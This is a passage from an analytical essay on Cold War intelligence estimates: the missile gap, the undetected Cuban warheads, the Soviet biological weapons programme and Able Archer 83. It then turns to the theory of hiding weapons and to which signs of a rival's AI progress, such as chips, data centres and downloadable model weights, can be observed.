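(1 − d)^k

Suppose also that analysts initially consider a small force of 5 sites and a large force of 50 equally likely. If d is 10 percent, the searchers have a 59 percent chance of missing all 5 sites and a 0.5 percent chance of missing all 50. After an empty search, the probability of the large force is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 59), or about 1 percent. If d is 2 percent, the searchers have a 90 percent chance of missing all 5 and a 36 percent chance of missing all 50. After an empty search, the large force then still has a probability of 36 ÷ (36 + 90), or about 29 percent.

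The analysts' starting beliefs matter too. If they initially think the large force is nine times as likely as the small one, an empty search lowers its probability to about 7 percent when d is 10 percent, but only to about 78 percent when d is 2 percent.

The services disagreed about both the chance of detection and Soviet aims. In the June 1961 estimate, the Army and Navy argued that a large programme would have been hard to miss because the Soviet missile was about twice the size of the American Atlas, used fuel that could not stay in it for long and depended on railways. They took the lack of evidence as further support for a small force. The Air Force replied that coverage was so poor that the agencies could expect to find only a small part of the programme. It also believed that the Soviets wanted clear military superiority, so it started with a stronger expectation that the missiles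 existed.

The calculation is less reassuring if one mistake can hide every site. Analysts looking for the wrong layout may miss 50 sites for the same reason they miss five. Kaplan describes briefings in which SAC's intelligence staff went further and argued that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Someone who believes this can treat every ordinary building as a possible launch site, so no practical search would prove them wrong.

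A large missile program could also leave evidence beyond its launch sites. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that the Soviets would have needed numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000, to build a force of 500 missiles by the expected dates. U-2 pilots could easily have missed some of the sites, but it was much harder to explain why no source had found signs of an effort that large.

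The shortage of flight tests was another clue. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, told Dulles that the Soviets must have tested far more than the six ICBMs the CIA had counted. His company's experience suggested that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so six were too few for a country expected to deploy 100 soon. An investigation found no missed tests, and over the following months Dulles and his staff gradually accepted that the deployment forecast was wrong.

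### How the agencies corrected the estimate

The agencies' main source of new evidence was CORONA, the first American spy satellite programme. Eisenhower approved it in February 1958, but the first thirteen attempts failed to produce photographs. In August 1960 a satellite returned film that provided more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's and gave no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk. Two more complexes appeared in photographs from June and July 1961.

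Analysts were also learning that the Soviets had a new missile. On October 24, 1960, one exploded during launch preparations at Tyuratam. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the area from Moscow and Dnepropetrovsk, followed by a three-month pause in launches. Clandestine sources later reported an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds. Further tests in early 1961 confirmed that the missile was a smaller, second-generation ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-7.

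This weakened the main assumption behind the forecasts. Analysts had seen the Soviets repeatedly test their first ICBM, the SS-6, and had inferred that they would deploy it widely. The tests showed that the missile flew well, but it was difficult to handle and needed extensive support facilities. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few and develop a replacement. The continuing tests had therefore been poor evidence that the Soviets wanted many SS-6s.

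Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, gave a more direct account. In a report of May 16, 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when there was practically none. His word alone was not enough to change the agencies' estimate, which on June 7 was still 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies also said that they could not tell whether they had found so little because of poor coverage or because there was little to find.

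They answered this question over the summer. The State Department edition of the September estimate records good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Analysts had identified only five confirmed or possible complexes, two of them in places they had not previously suspected. In the earlier example's terms, d had risen to about 50 percent for the most likely areas. At that rate, searchers should find about 25 of 50 sites, so it became very hard to believe in a large force. They could still easily miss one or two small complexes, and the upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for this.

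After seeing the new photographs, the agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them able to reach Western Europe, and became more confident of it. Khrushchev had lied about the missiles that could reach the United States, but a large force did back his threats to America's allies.

### What the error and its correction did

The fear of falling behind changed American weapons programmes. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to begin or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. The Air Force also spread its bombers among more bases and began keeping some of them in the air. The effect of the false estimates is difficult to separate from that of Sputnik, which was a real achievement. Some measures were also useful against a small Soviet force, because they made a surprise attack less likely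 to succeed.

The error also spread because few people could see how uncertain the estimates were. After 1958, the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND. RAND's strategists relied on the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. According to Kaplan, they thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack with only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, but some agencies expected the Soviets to have only 50. Kennedy warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the most dangerous years would probably be 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still have enough nuclear weapons to devastate the Soviet Union, but doubted that it could use them successfully if the Soviets struck first.

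Eisenhower was less worried. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap, and Goodpaster told him that many of the assumptions behind it had been false. Eisenhower also knew about the U-2 flights, which he could not mention in public. He was right about the missile gap, but his critics could not check this, and many concluded that he was complacent or misled.

Kennedy's officials soon came to the same view. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, recalled in an interview published by the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had decided the gap was in America's favour. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House. The intelligence agencies still expected far too many Soviet ICBMs, but Gilpatric and McNamara compared the two arsenals as a whole, including their total explosive power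 and reliability.

The correction came during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was demanding a German peace treaty that threatened Western access to the city, and in August 1961 the East German government began to build the Berlin Wall. On October 21, a month after the new estimate, Gilpatric gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, that Kennedy had approved. It told Khrushchev that the United States knew he was bluffing, without revealing how it knew. Time's *Our Real Strength* includes Gilpatric's claim that the United States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. A news report in Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed* (1961) also quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe the Kremlin's boasts.

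In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric says that the speech had two purposes, one of which concerned the Soviet Union and access to Berlin. He also connects the speech with discussions among the NATO allies. The new estimate gave American leaders good reason to stand firm, because Khrushchev could not hope to disarm the United States. But the speech cannot have made Khrushchev drop his year-end deadline for the treaty, since he had already done so on October 17. The speech also did not end the confrontation at once, as American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin on October 27. By exposing Soviet weakness, it may have given Khrushchev another reason to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

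The American build-up continued. In the same speech that described American superiority, Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM, which he said were needed to protect American forces against future Soviet improvements. Bird and Bird argue that the corrected estimate gave the government a sounder basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963. But the government had enlarged the main missile programmes by then.

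### Did later estimates err too low?

Critics later accused the intelligence agencies of making the opposite mistake in the 1960s, and the CIA's own historians largely agree. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* finds that the agencies underestimated future ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had previously overestimated, though the later error was a much smaller share of the Soviet force. The agencies had failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile forces.

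In their October 1963 estimate, the agencies expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 operational ICBM launchers by mid-1969. The real number was roughly 1,000, so even the top of the range was about 30 percent too low. That was a much smaller error than in the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961, which had been 35 to 50 times the true number.

The agencies could count Soviet launchers when they made this later mistake. By October 1963 they had located 18 complexes with about 220 launchers, including those still under construction. Their forecasts for the near future were also reasonably good. In September 1961 they had expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the later count was 91. The Air Force had expected about 250. But satellite photographs could not reveal a decision that Soviet leaders had not yet made. Khrushchev was keeping military spending fairly stable in 1963. The leaders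 who removed him in 1964 abandoned that restraint and built up nuclear and conventional forces.

The charge is a fair criticism of long-range forecasts and a useful warning against assuming that a rival will remain cautious. But it does not mean that the agencies should have kept the high estimates of 1960. Those estimates were wrong about missiles expected within months, while the later forecasts were wrong about what a different group of leaders would build over six years.

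### Why SALT limited launchers

By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two superpowers could count each other's launchers well enough to base an agreement on the counts. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed in May 1972, froze the number of fixed ICBM launchers on each side and restricted missile submarines and their launchers. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each country would use its own satellites and other technical means to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately conceal weapons to obstruct the checks.

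Launchers were the practical choice because they were large, stayed in one place and took a long time to build. In June 1961 the agencies had estimated that a Soviet launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build and needed special construction teams and railway connections. A satellite could therefore pass over a site many times before it was ready. The purpose of a silo is also obvious, whereas it is not obvious whether a data centre is training an advanced AI system.

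Stored missiles were much harder to count because they could be in a factory, a depot or a covered railway wagon. In its 1961 document, the CIA assumed that the Soviets had about three missiles for every two launchers, plus others on their way to units and more for testing and training, but acknowledged that it had little evidence for these ratios. The agencies also thought the Soviets could reload a launcher and fire again some hours later. A limit on launchers therefore limited the first salvo, which mattered most in a surprise attack, but only partly limited the total number of missiles a country could fire.

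Warheads were even easier to hide, because they were inside the missile's nose cone. By 1972 the United States was putting several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target, and the Soviet Union later did the same. This required no new silos, so the number of warheads could grow rapidly while the number of launchers remained frozen. SALT had limited launchers, which each side could count, and the competition moved to what the agreement did not limit, such as the number of warheads on each missile.

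The SALT II agreement of 1979 was meant to close part of this gap by using flight tests. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every launcher of the type built for that missile as if it held one, whatever was inside. It also barred both countries from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than they had already tested on it. The negotiators used the distinction in Kent's note, since the Americans still could not look inside a Soviet silo but could watch the tests and count the silos. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

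## Weapons kept hidden in the Cold War and what hiding them did

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos by the time of the first SALT agreement in 1972, but a launcher is only one part of a weapon. In October 1962, American aircraft found Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba but none of the 158 nuclear warheads that had reached the island by sea. American leaders had a good count of the most visible weapons but did not know whether an invading army would face nuclear weapons.

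### Missiles, warheads and troops in Cuba

On October 14, 1962, a U-2 photographed missile bases under construction in western Cuba, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. Low-flying aircraft then photographed the sites repeatedly, so analysts could follow the work almost day by day. The State Department's *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), an assessment by three American intelligence bodies, reported that by October 27 analysts had seen 33 medium-range missiles and believed five of the six launch sites were ready. A day later, they judged in *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962) that all 24 launchers could fire within six to eight hours of an order.

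The count of launchers was exactly right. Norris's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), a tally of both sides' nuclear forces, reports that the Soviets had brought 24 launchers and 42 missiles, six of them for training. The number of launchers ready to fire is less certain, even now. Norris cites the Soviet missile commander, Igor Statsenko, for the claim that only six to eight were operational when the order to dismantle them arrived on October 28. But the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes a report from around December 1962 in which Statsenko wrote that the division could fire from all 24 on October 27. American analysts overstated the number of ready launchers by a factor of three or four if the lower figure is correct, but were almost exactly right if the higher one is.

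Analysts did much worse with the warheads. The cargo ship *Indigirka* had brought 90 of them on October 4, ten days before the U-2 flight. The *Aleksandrovsk* arrived with 68 more on October 23, hours before the American blockade began. Twenty-four of those 68 stayed on board because the longer-range missiles they were meant for never reached Cuba.

Of the 158 warheads, 98 were tactical, for use on the battlefield or against nearby targets. Eighty of these were for FKR cruise missiles, and each had a yield of 14 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. Another 12 were for Luna rockets, which NATO called FROGs, and six were bombs for Il-28 aircraft.

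| | American estimate during the crisis | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range launchers | 24 | 24 |
| Medium-range missiles | 33 seen by October 27 | 42, including 6 for training |
| Warheads for ballistic missiles | None found, but analysts advised assuming they were there | 60, including 24 never unloaded |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | None found | 98 |
| Soviet troops | 8,000–10,000 by October 22 | 41,902 on October 24 |

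Kennedy repeatedly asked the CIA where the Soviet warheads in Cuba were, and American aircraft photographed their storage site several times. The National Security Archive (2008) draws on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, who examined the original film and interviewed Soviet veterans. On October 16 the CIA called an underground store at Bejucal the "best candidate" for a nuclear storage site. But analysts expected the Soviets to guard nuclear warheads heavily, and Bejucal had only one fence. By October 22 the analysts had turned their attention to a site with double fences and guard tents. Bejucal was in fact the central depot. On October 23, 25 and 26, low-flying aircraft photographed the vans that carried the warheads.

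The analysts were looking for the wrong layout. In its *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, the CIA noted that nobody had identified storage facilities "of the standard, highly secure Soviet type", but the Soviets were not using that type. The same expectation had led analysts to wrongly suspect that a double-fenced area at Bahia Honda was an entry port for nuclear weapons. By October 28 they had decided that it handled missile fuel.

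Analysts also misidentified some of the weapons meant to carry tactical warheads, mistaking the FKRs for a similar coastal-defense missile armed with conventional explosives.

The U.S. estimate of Soviet troops in Cuba rose throughout the crisis but stayed below the actual number. In an article reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*, Raymond Garthoff traced the estimate from 4,500 on October 3 to between 12,000 and 16,000 on November 19. Even a retrospective estimate in early 1963 put the number at 22,000, about half the actual figure. Soldiers are easier to hide than launchers because they can arrive below decks and live in ordinary camps.

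### What an invasion would have met

The American military was meanwhile preparing to invade Cuba. On October 27 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended air strikes followed by an invasion. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, told Kennedy in a November 2 memorandum that the plans were "adequate and feasible" if nobody used nuclear weapons. He expected about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days. The memorandum, which appears in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contains no casualty estimate for a nuclear battle because there was no experience to base one on. Taylor said only that American forces might "lose very heavily at the outset" and would retaliate with overwhelming nuclear force.

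Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Defense Secretary, later said in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2001) that most of Kennedy's advisers favoured an attack on Cuba, and only because they believed there were no nuclear warheads there. The documents from 1962 do not fully support this. On October 28 the intelligence committees had no direct knowledge of warheads, but they thought it "prudent to assume" that the ballistic missiles had them. McNamara described a lack of evidence for warheads as a belief that there were none.

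The more serious mistake was about the tactical weapons. American planners saw a Luna launcher in photographs taken on October 25 and knew that it could fire a nuclear rocket. Taylor and the director of the CIA, John McCone, thought nuclear warheads might have come with it. But most planning discounted the possibility, according to the National Security Archive, and nobody recognised the much larger force of FKRs. Some of these stood 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantanamo, which they were to destroy if war came. The invaders would also have faced at least four times as many Soviet troops as they expected.

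Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders could have used these weapons without permission. In September, Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky had an order drafted that would have allowed it if the Americans attacked and the commanders could not reach Moscow, but he never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped to plan the deployment, said that the commanders had received the same instruction orally. The historian Mark Kramer argues that Moscow kept strict control throughout. On October 27 Moscow explicitly forbade the use of tactical nuclear weapons without its orders, which suggests that it feared someone might use them. Norris quotes a judgement that the local commanders probably could physically have fired the weapons, whatever their orders, if the units guarding the warheads agreed.

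An invasion would therefore have been far more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers thought. But knowing about the warheads might not have made the crisis safer. It would have been a strong argument against invading, but it could also have led to demands for an immediate strike on the storage sites. Norris thinks confirmation of dozens of tactical warheads might have complicated the outcome. The October 28 settlement covered "the weapons you call offensive", in Khrushchev's phrase, and Kennedy did not ask for the removal of weapons he did not know about.

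For some weeks the Soviets intended to leave the tactical warheads in Cuba and eventually transfer them to the Cubans. Fidel Castro wanted to keep them and suggested hiding them in caves. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy, came to think that Castro was too independent an ally to trust with nuclear weapons. Moscow withdrew the warheads because it had grown afraid of its ally, which achieved part of Washington's aim without Washington having asked. They left by ship on December 1, and American intelligence did not know what the ship was carrying.

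The Americans unknowingly took another risk at sea, where four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On October 27 the US Navy dropped small practice charges to signal one of them, B-59, to surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow and thought that war might have begun. According to the submarine's communications intelligence officer, whom Norris quotes, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him down. The Navy might have chosen a gentler signal if it had known what the submarine carried.

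### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade, compared with 59 days for the warheads in Cuba. In 1972 it signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. At about the same time it began a massive expansion of the programme, which dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme became the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in history.

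Soviet leaders put much of the new work in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's task was to manage a secret project, code-named Ferment, to develop strains of disease that had never existed in nature. Civilian institutes provided good cover because a laboratory that grows bacteria needs much the same equipment whether it is developing a vaccine, a pesticide or a weapon.

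The most important advances also left little for a satellite to photograph. In testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the weapons researcher Milton Leitenberg explains that before 1972 both superpowers used classical selection, in which scientists grew many generations of a microbe and kept the hardiest and most virulent. Genetic engineering could give a strain new properties without requiring a new kind of building, so a photograph of an institute's roof would look the same before and after its staff learned to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

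Western governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The outbreak was evidence that the Soviets were working with anthrax, but Western governments could learn little from it about how many institutes were involved or what else they were making.

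Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western intelligence its first good account of the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Wright's (2001) obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, describes a network of secret laboratories where several thousand scientists and technicians worked on anthrax, plague, Ebola and other diseases. According to CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, Pasechnik put the programme at ten times the size Western experts had believed. Such a round number would be hard to verify, but British and American leaders took his account seriously enough to press Mikhail Gorbachev to open the sites to inspection. A second defector, the former Biopreparat deputy director Ken Alibek, told the Americans much more in 1992.

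Satellites had soon confirmed Penkovsky's report on Soviet ICBMs, but they could not confirm Pasechnik's account. For that, the West needed inspectors who could enter the laboratories, question the staff and take samples, but the convention had no system for sending them.

Secrecy also misled the Soviets about their rival. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but American intelligence agents spread false stories that it was continuing in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a history of the Soviet programme in which Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argue that these stories may have contributed to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The Soviets could not easily tell that the stories were false. They were hiding their own programme in civilian institutes, so the lack of visible American weapons plants did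 not suggest to them that the Americans had stopped.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet intelligence could observe much of this activity, but not whether NATO intended to stop at a rehearsal.

The National Security Archive found in declassified chronologies that the exercise had at least four elements that those of earlier years did not, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights that kept radio silence. An observer who knew what a normal autumn exercise looked like would have noticed the changes. They had innocent explanations, since armies try to make exercises realistic, but preparations for an attack might have looked similar.

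The Soviet Union and its allies responded with military preparations. In a 1990 report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers with access to secret intelligence, called the response "unparalleled in scale". The board thought Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that NATO would use the exercise to cover a real attack (National Security Archive). It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2015).

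Part of the evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe at the time. Signals intelligence showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021). Perroots decided not to raise the American alert level in response, and later asked what might have happened if he had. Raising it would have been a normal precaution, but Soviet officers who already feared an attack could have taken it as confirmation.

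Others think this account greatly exaggerates the danger. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American intelligence reports cannot settle what the Soviets believed, and that the best evidence is in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact countries. Those archives and interviews with senior Soviet officials do not support the claim that the exercise almost escalated out of control. Some American intelligence reports from 1983 and 1984 also judged that Moscow did not expect a confrontation soon, despite the impression its propaganda gave, according to the official State Department history reproduced by the National Security Archive. A 1984 CIA review played down the danger too.

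The two sides of this debate rely on different kinds of evidence. Intercepted signals can show that an air army was preparing its weapons, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because a cautious commander might order the same preparations without expecting an attack. The archives are better evidence of what leaders thought, but records from East European allies may not reveal every fear in Moscow. It is quite possible that some Soviet units prepared for the worst while the political leaders did not believe that war was coming. The evidence supports the view that a misunderstanding was possible and that a higher American alert could have worsened it, but not that the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war.

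After the war scare, President Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were really afraid of the United States and wanted to discuss it with them "face to face", according to the National Security Archive. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to declassify a related document, and the State Department then removed some of the records of the scare from its published history. The National Security Archive republished them in November 2025.

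### When it pays to hide a weapon

A weapon can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviets have built a machine that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks them, but they have not yet announced it when a rogue American general sends bombers. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the film to introduce a real problem, that of clandestine capabilities. The Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines these as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective.

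If a state reveals a hidden weapon, its rival may find a countermeasure, but if the state keeps the weapon secret, the rival will underestimate its strength and may press it too hard. Most earlier scholars concluded that states would rarely reveal clandestine capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long argue that a long peacetime competition can give states more reason to reveal them, because a state may spend decades trying to influence its rival without fighting.

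They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, because the owner then has less to lose if a countermeasure defeats one version. They also find disclosure more likely when the rival may not be able to respond effectively. For instance, a state might let its rival learn that it can track the rival's submarines if the rival could not make them quieter for many years. Disclosure can also inform other countries. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debated the risk that a revealed technology will spread.

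A state may also want to look weaker than it is. In most theories of crisis bargaining, a strong state has to prove that it is not bluffing by sending a costly signal, an action so expensive or risky that a weak state would not imitate it. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that this can be a mistake if the crisis ends in war, since a rival that has recognised the state's strength will be better prepared to fight. In Slantchev's model of a crisis with an ultimatum, a strong state may behave like a weak one during bargaining, accepting the risk of a worse deal in return for surprise if bargaining fails. Khrushchev did the opposite when he boasted about ICBMs to make the Soviet Union look stronger than it was.

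Slantchev's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American forces had defeated the North Korean army, and Washington was considering unifying the country by force. American officials studied reconnaissance flights, the Chinese press and reports from allies, and concluded China would stay out. Slantchev notes that in late November they believed at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea, when more than 300,000 experienced troops were there. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, found China's secrecy puzzling because it brought "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". If Washington had seen the whole force, it might have halted its advance, and China might not have needed to fight.

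Concealment is most likely to pay when the weapon's advantage depends on surprise, when the rival could counter it quickly and cheaply, and when the owner expects to fight more than to bargain. A simple calculation, which is illustrative and not taken from Slantchev or from Green and Long, shows how these conditions work together. Concealment pays if:

p × c × A > (1 − p) × B

The chance of war is p, and A is what the weapon would be worth in a war if the rival were unprepared. The variable c is the share of that value the owner would lose if the rival knew about the weapon, which is high when surprise is essential or a countermeasure is easy. B is what the owner would gain by revealing the weapon if there is no war, such as a better agreement.

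Suppose that A is 100 and B is 20. If disclosure would destroy 80 percent of the weapon's wartime value (c = 0.8), concealment is the better choice whenever the chance of war is above 20 percent, and that threshold rises to 50 percent if disclosure would destroy only 20 percent of the value. For flaws that an AI system finds in a rival's software, c would be high, because the rival can repair them once it learns of them.

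The calculation doesn't account for how the decision itself can change p. Revealing a finished weapon may deter an attack and make war less likely, but revealing an unfinished one may persuade the rival to attack before the weapon is ready.

The Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba had to become known at some point, or they could not deter an American invasion or improve the Soviet position in negotiations. But while the sites were unfinished, the United States could respond with a blockade or an air strike, which would be much harder once the missiles could fire. Khrushchev therefore had reason to hide them first and reveal them later. Norris notes that the Soviets expected to bring them in secretly and thought the United States would not respond once it found out.

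They were wrong on both points, and the first mistake was avoidable. Statsenko flew over Cuba in July 1962 and saw that there were too few palm trees to hide the missiles, according to Bunk's *Blundering on the Brink*. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok call the operation a poorly planned gamble in a passage quoted by the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, and Soviet documents released in 2022 support their judgment.

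The tactical warheads were easier to conceal, but the Soviets had less reason to hide them. Khrushchev did not want to fight, and Gribkov recalled that Soviet leaders knew American strategic nuclear forces outnumbered theirs by about 17 to 1. They had far more to gain from preventing an invasion than from surprising the invaders. Secrecy still had some military value, because surprise would have made the warheads more effective against troops crowded onto ships and beaches, and the Americans could prepare a response if they knew about the weapons. Norris reports that American planners added short-range nuclear missiles to the invasion plans after discovering the Lunas, though on October 31 the Joint Chiefs decided against using tactical nuclear weapons in an invasion.

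Norris quotes a historian who found no evidence of any plan to disclose the tactical weapons or use them as a deterrent. The secrecy did help Moscow in one way, because Washington could not demand the weapons' removal as it did with the Il-28 bombers. This helped Khrushchev keep the tactical weapons in Cuba for a few more weeks, but it would have been of little use if the Americans had landed.

Secrecy made more sense for the biological weapons, though surprise was only part of the reason. Doctors would lose time treating plague patients with the usual antibiotics if they did not know the strain was resistant. A country that did know could stockpile other drugs, but a new vaccine might take years, so the countermeasure was not especially quick or cheap. The more important reason was that disclosure would have exposed a breach of the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons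 to deter an attack and would have gained little by announcing a second deterrent it had promised not to possess. In the calculation's terms, B was negative, so concealment was the better choice even if war was very unlikely.

Able Archer involved no secret weapon, but the same reasoning helps to explain why a visible exercise could alarm Moscow. A surprise attack would have depended on catching Soviet forces unprepared, because the Soviets could have quickly reduced the attacker's advantage by dispersing aircraft and raising their alert level. An attacker would therefore have had good reason to disguise its preparations as an exercise. Able Archer differed from a disguised attack in that NATO did not expect to fight, and Soviet intelligence could not check this by watching the exercise.

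## What can and cannot be seen of a rival's AI progress

Analysts can observe a lot about a rival's AI industry. Developers buy chips in bulk, put up large buildings, contract for electricity, publish papers and sell access to their models. Much of this evidence is free and legal to collect. But some of the factors that most affect who is ahead leave few outward signs, and they can change quickly while the buildings stay the same.

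### Chips, data centres and electricity

Chip purchases are the most direct evidence of how much compute a country has. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so their sales give an analyst a rough idea of how many a country has bought openly. Sales figures miss chips that arrive illegally, and American export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to smuggle them. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled compute among the ways Chinese developers draw on American technology. Sales figures also miss computing power that companies rent abroad.

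Even a correct count of a rival's chips does not reveal their purpose. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a false positive, in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In the opposite case, a false negative, American spy agencies would fail to notice that Chinese developers had adopted a powerful new model design.

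Data centres are much harder to hide than chips. Satellites can photograph the halls, cooling equipment and substations, and the power supply limits how many chips can run there. For example, if a site receives 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a full site holds between 50,000 and about 71,000 chips. An estimate within this range would be wrong by about 40 percent at most, whereas the American forecast of Soviet launchers in February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. But an analyst would not know what the chips were being used for.

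### Released models and downloadable weights

The best evidence of a model's quality is the model itself. Anyone can test a model that a company sells to the public. Some companies also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a rival government can download the model and run it in private.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has done this with several Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. Without needing help from Z.ai, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the company's published results to check that its set-up worked.

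The tests also let CAISI check the developer's claims. Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.2 ranked roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two models from the American developer Anthropic, on standard coding benchmarks. On its own software test, which Z.ai could not have trained on, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Questions from public tests often end up in training data, so a model may reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, also did worse in CAISI's private tests than its developer's technical report suggested.

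Rivals cannot tell from a model's weights what the training cost, which methods the developer tried or what the developer has kept back. A developer's safety measures also reveal little about what a hostile user could do with its model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove such refusals.

### The tools around a model

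Two testers can also get quite different results from the same model weights, depending on how they use the model. Developers connect a model to software that lets it run programs, search files and check its own work, and they decide how long it may spend on a problem.

CAISI's own results show how test conditions can change a model's score. On a public test of 489 real programming problems, its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and the amount of text each model may produce. On mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended instruction, which is only to give an explanation, an answer and a level of confidence.

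If one line of instructions makes this much difference, months of engineering by a rival's military could make far more. Tests of a downloaded model are therefore better evidence of its minimum capabilities than of its maximum.

### Papers, hiring and espionage

A published paper can show outsiders how a developer made its training more efficient, which they could not learn from a satellite photograph. But the developer chooses what to publish, and it has commercial reasons to keep its most valuable methods secret. A lack of papers may mean that the developer has made no progress or that it has stopped sharing its progress.

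Job advertisements and the movements of well-known researchers show what a company is working on and how fast it is growing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's recent acceleration. But as AI systems do more of the research, the number of researchers will become a poorer measure of how much research a company can do.

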